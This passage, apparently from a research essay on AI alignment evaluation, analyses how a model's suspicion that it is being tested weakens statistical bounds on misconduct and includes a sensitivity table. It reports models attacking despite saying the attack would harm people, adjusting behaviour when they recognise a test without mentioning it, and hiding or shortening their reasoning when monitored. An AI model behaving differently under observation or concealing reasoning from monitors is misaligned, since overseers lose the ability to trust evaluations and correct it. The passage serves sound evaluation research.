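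What an agent says it would do may not match its actions, so Bellot and colleagues leave verbal reports out of their theory. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Either the stated belief did not guide the action, or harm to people counted for little in whatever the model was maximizing. In either case, someone who had only the model's answers would have predicted its actions wrongly. The problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar ones.

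### When the agent suspects a test

An agent can respond to hidden variables such as its own suspicion of being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such suspicion is presumably rarer when the model fixes a bug for a paying customer, but nobody has published a comparison.

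Tests of AI models often find no bad actions. For example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. If n tests find no bad actions, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such actions is about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 tests.

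Suppose a model considers that it might be in a test in 96% of those 1,000 cases, but never in deployment. If only the other 4% resemble deployment, only 40 of the 1,000 clean tests count, and the upper limit is 3/40, or about 7.5%. Γ-biased sampling gives the same answer. Cases without suspicion make up 4% of the source and 100% of the target, so they become 25 times as common. Multiplying the original 0.3% limit by 25 gives 7.5%.

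This is the worst case because it treats every test with suspicion as worthless. Considering a test is not the same as acting on it, and an analyst who thinks that suspicion has a limited effect can make the limit explicit. Let k be the largest plausible ratio between the rate of bad actions without suspicion and the rate with it. If the overall rate in tests is at most e, the rate in deployment is at most

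k · e / (0.96 + 0.04k).

| Bad actions without suspicion, compared with suspicion (k) | 95% upper limit in deployment |
|---|---|
| Equally common | 0.3% |
| Up to 2 times as common | 0.6% |
| Up to 5 times as common | 1.3% |
| Up to 25 times as common | 3.8% |
| No limit | 7.5% |

For a company that would accept a rate of 1%, the tipping point is a k of about 3.7. All these figures assume that the two kinds of case are otherwise alike. If the tests that raised no suspicion were mostly tasks with little opportunity for misconduct, even the 7.5% would be too low.

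Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 give some evidence of how often suspicion affects behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, meaning that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. If an evaluator threw out 43% of 1,000 clean tests and trusted the rest, the upper limit would be 3/570, or about 0.5%, which is much closer to 0.3% than to 7.5%. But the audits used different tests from AISI's, and the choices that suspicion affects may not matter for safety.

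cheema objects that the published results offer little or no estimate of how suspicion changes behaviour, in either direction or size. The direction isn't obvious. Evaluators mostly worry that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, which would make k greater than 1. In the July incident, however, the belief that nothing was real accompanied an attack, and a model that reasons this way may behave worse under suspicion. It may also be suspicious in real use, as Mythos 5 was about people who really existed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, with improved training and awareness of the test as the rival explanations. Clean tests fit both, and the two explanations imply different behaviour in deployment.

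Theorem 1 does not solve this problem. If Z = 1 means that the agent takes its situation to be real, q is 0.04 in the illustration, and the right side of the condition is 0.96/0.04 = 24. No difference in value can exceed 1, so the observer can't rule out any action by reasoning from consequences alone. Even at q = 0.57, the observer could rule out the bad action only if it were worse than the alternative by more than 75% of the scale. The 40 tests without suspicion are more informative than the theorem because they show what the agent chose, not just what would have followed from each choice.

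Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. AISI built its simulated coding environment on Petri, Anthropic's open-source framework for alignment tests, and substantially reduced how often models considered that they were being tested. It also ran the simulation on tasks from its staff's real use of a coding agent, to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. If more realistic tests cut the share of suspicious cases from 96% to 50%, then 500 of 1,000 clean tests would count even in the worst case, and the upper limit would fall from 7.5% to 0.6%.

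That calculation depends on telling which cases involve suspicion, and a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to this. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that tools for reading Mythos's internal states showed it recognizing tests and adjusting its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning. It also says that Apollo Research, an evaluation group, saw so much awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Written reasoning may also be getting less reliable as a guide. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misconduct are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, adds that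 recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told a monitor was watching.

Sensitivity analysis does not seem to be an established way of handling test suspicion, and the table above is an illustration, not a published method. The main difficulty is choosing k, because an evaluator cannot measure the ratio for a model with no recorded bad actions. The evaluator could instead compare how often the model commits a milder, more common violation, such as taking a forbidden shortcut, with and without signs of suspicion, and use that ratio as a benchmark. This would be better than guessing, but a model might hide serious violations from evaluators more carefully than shortcuts, which would make the benchmark too small.
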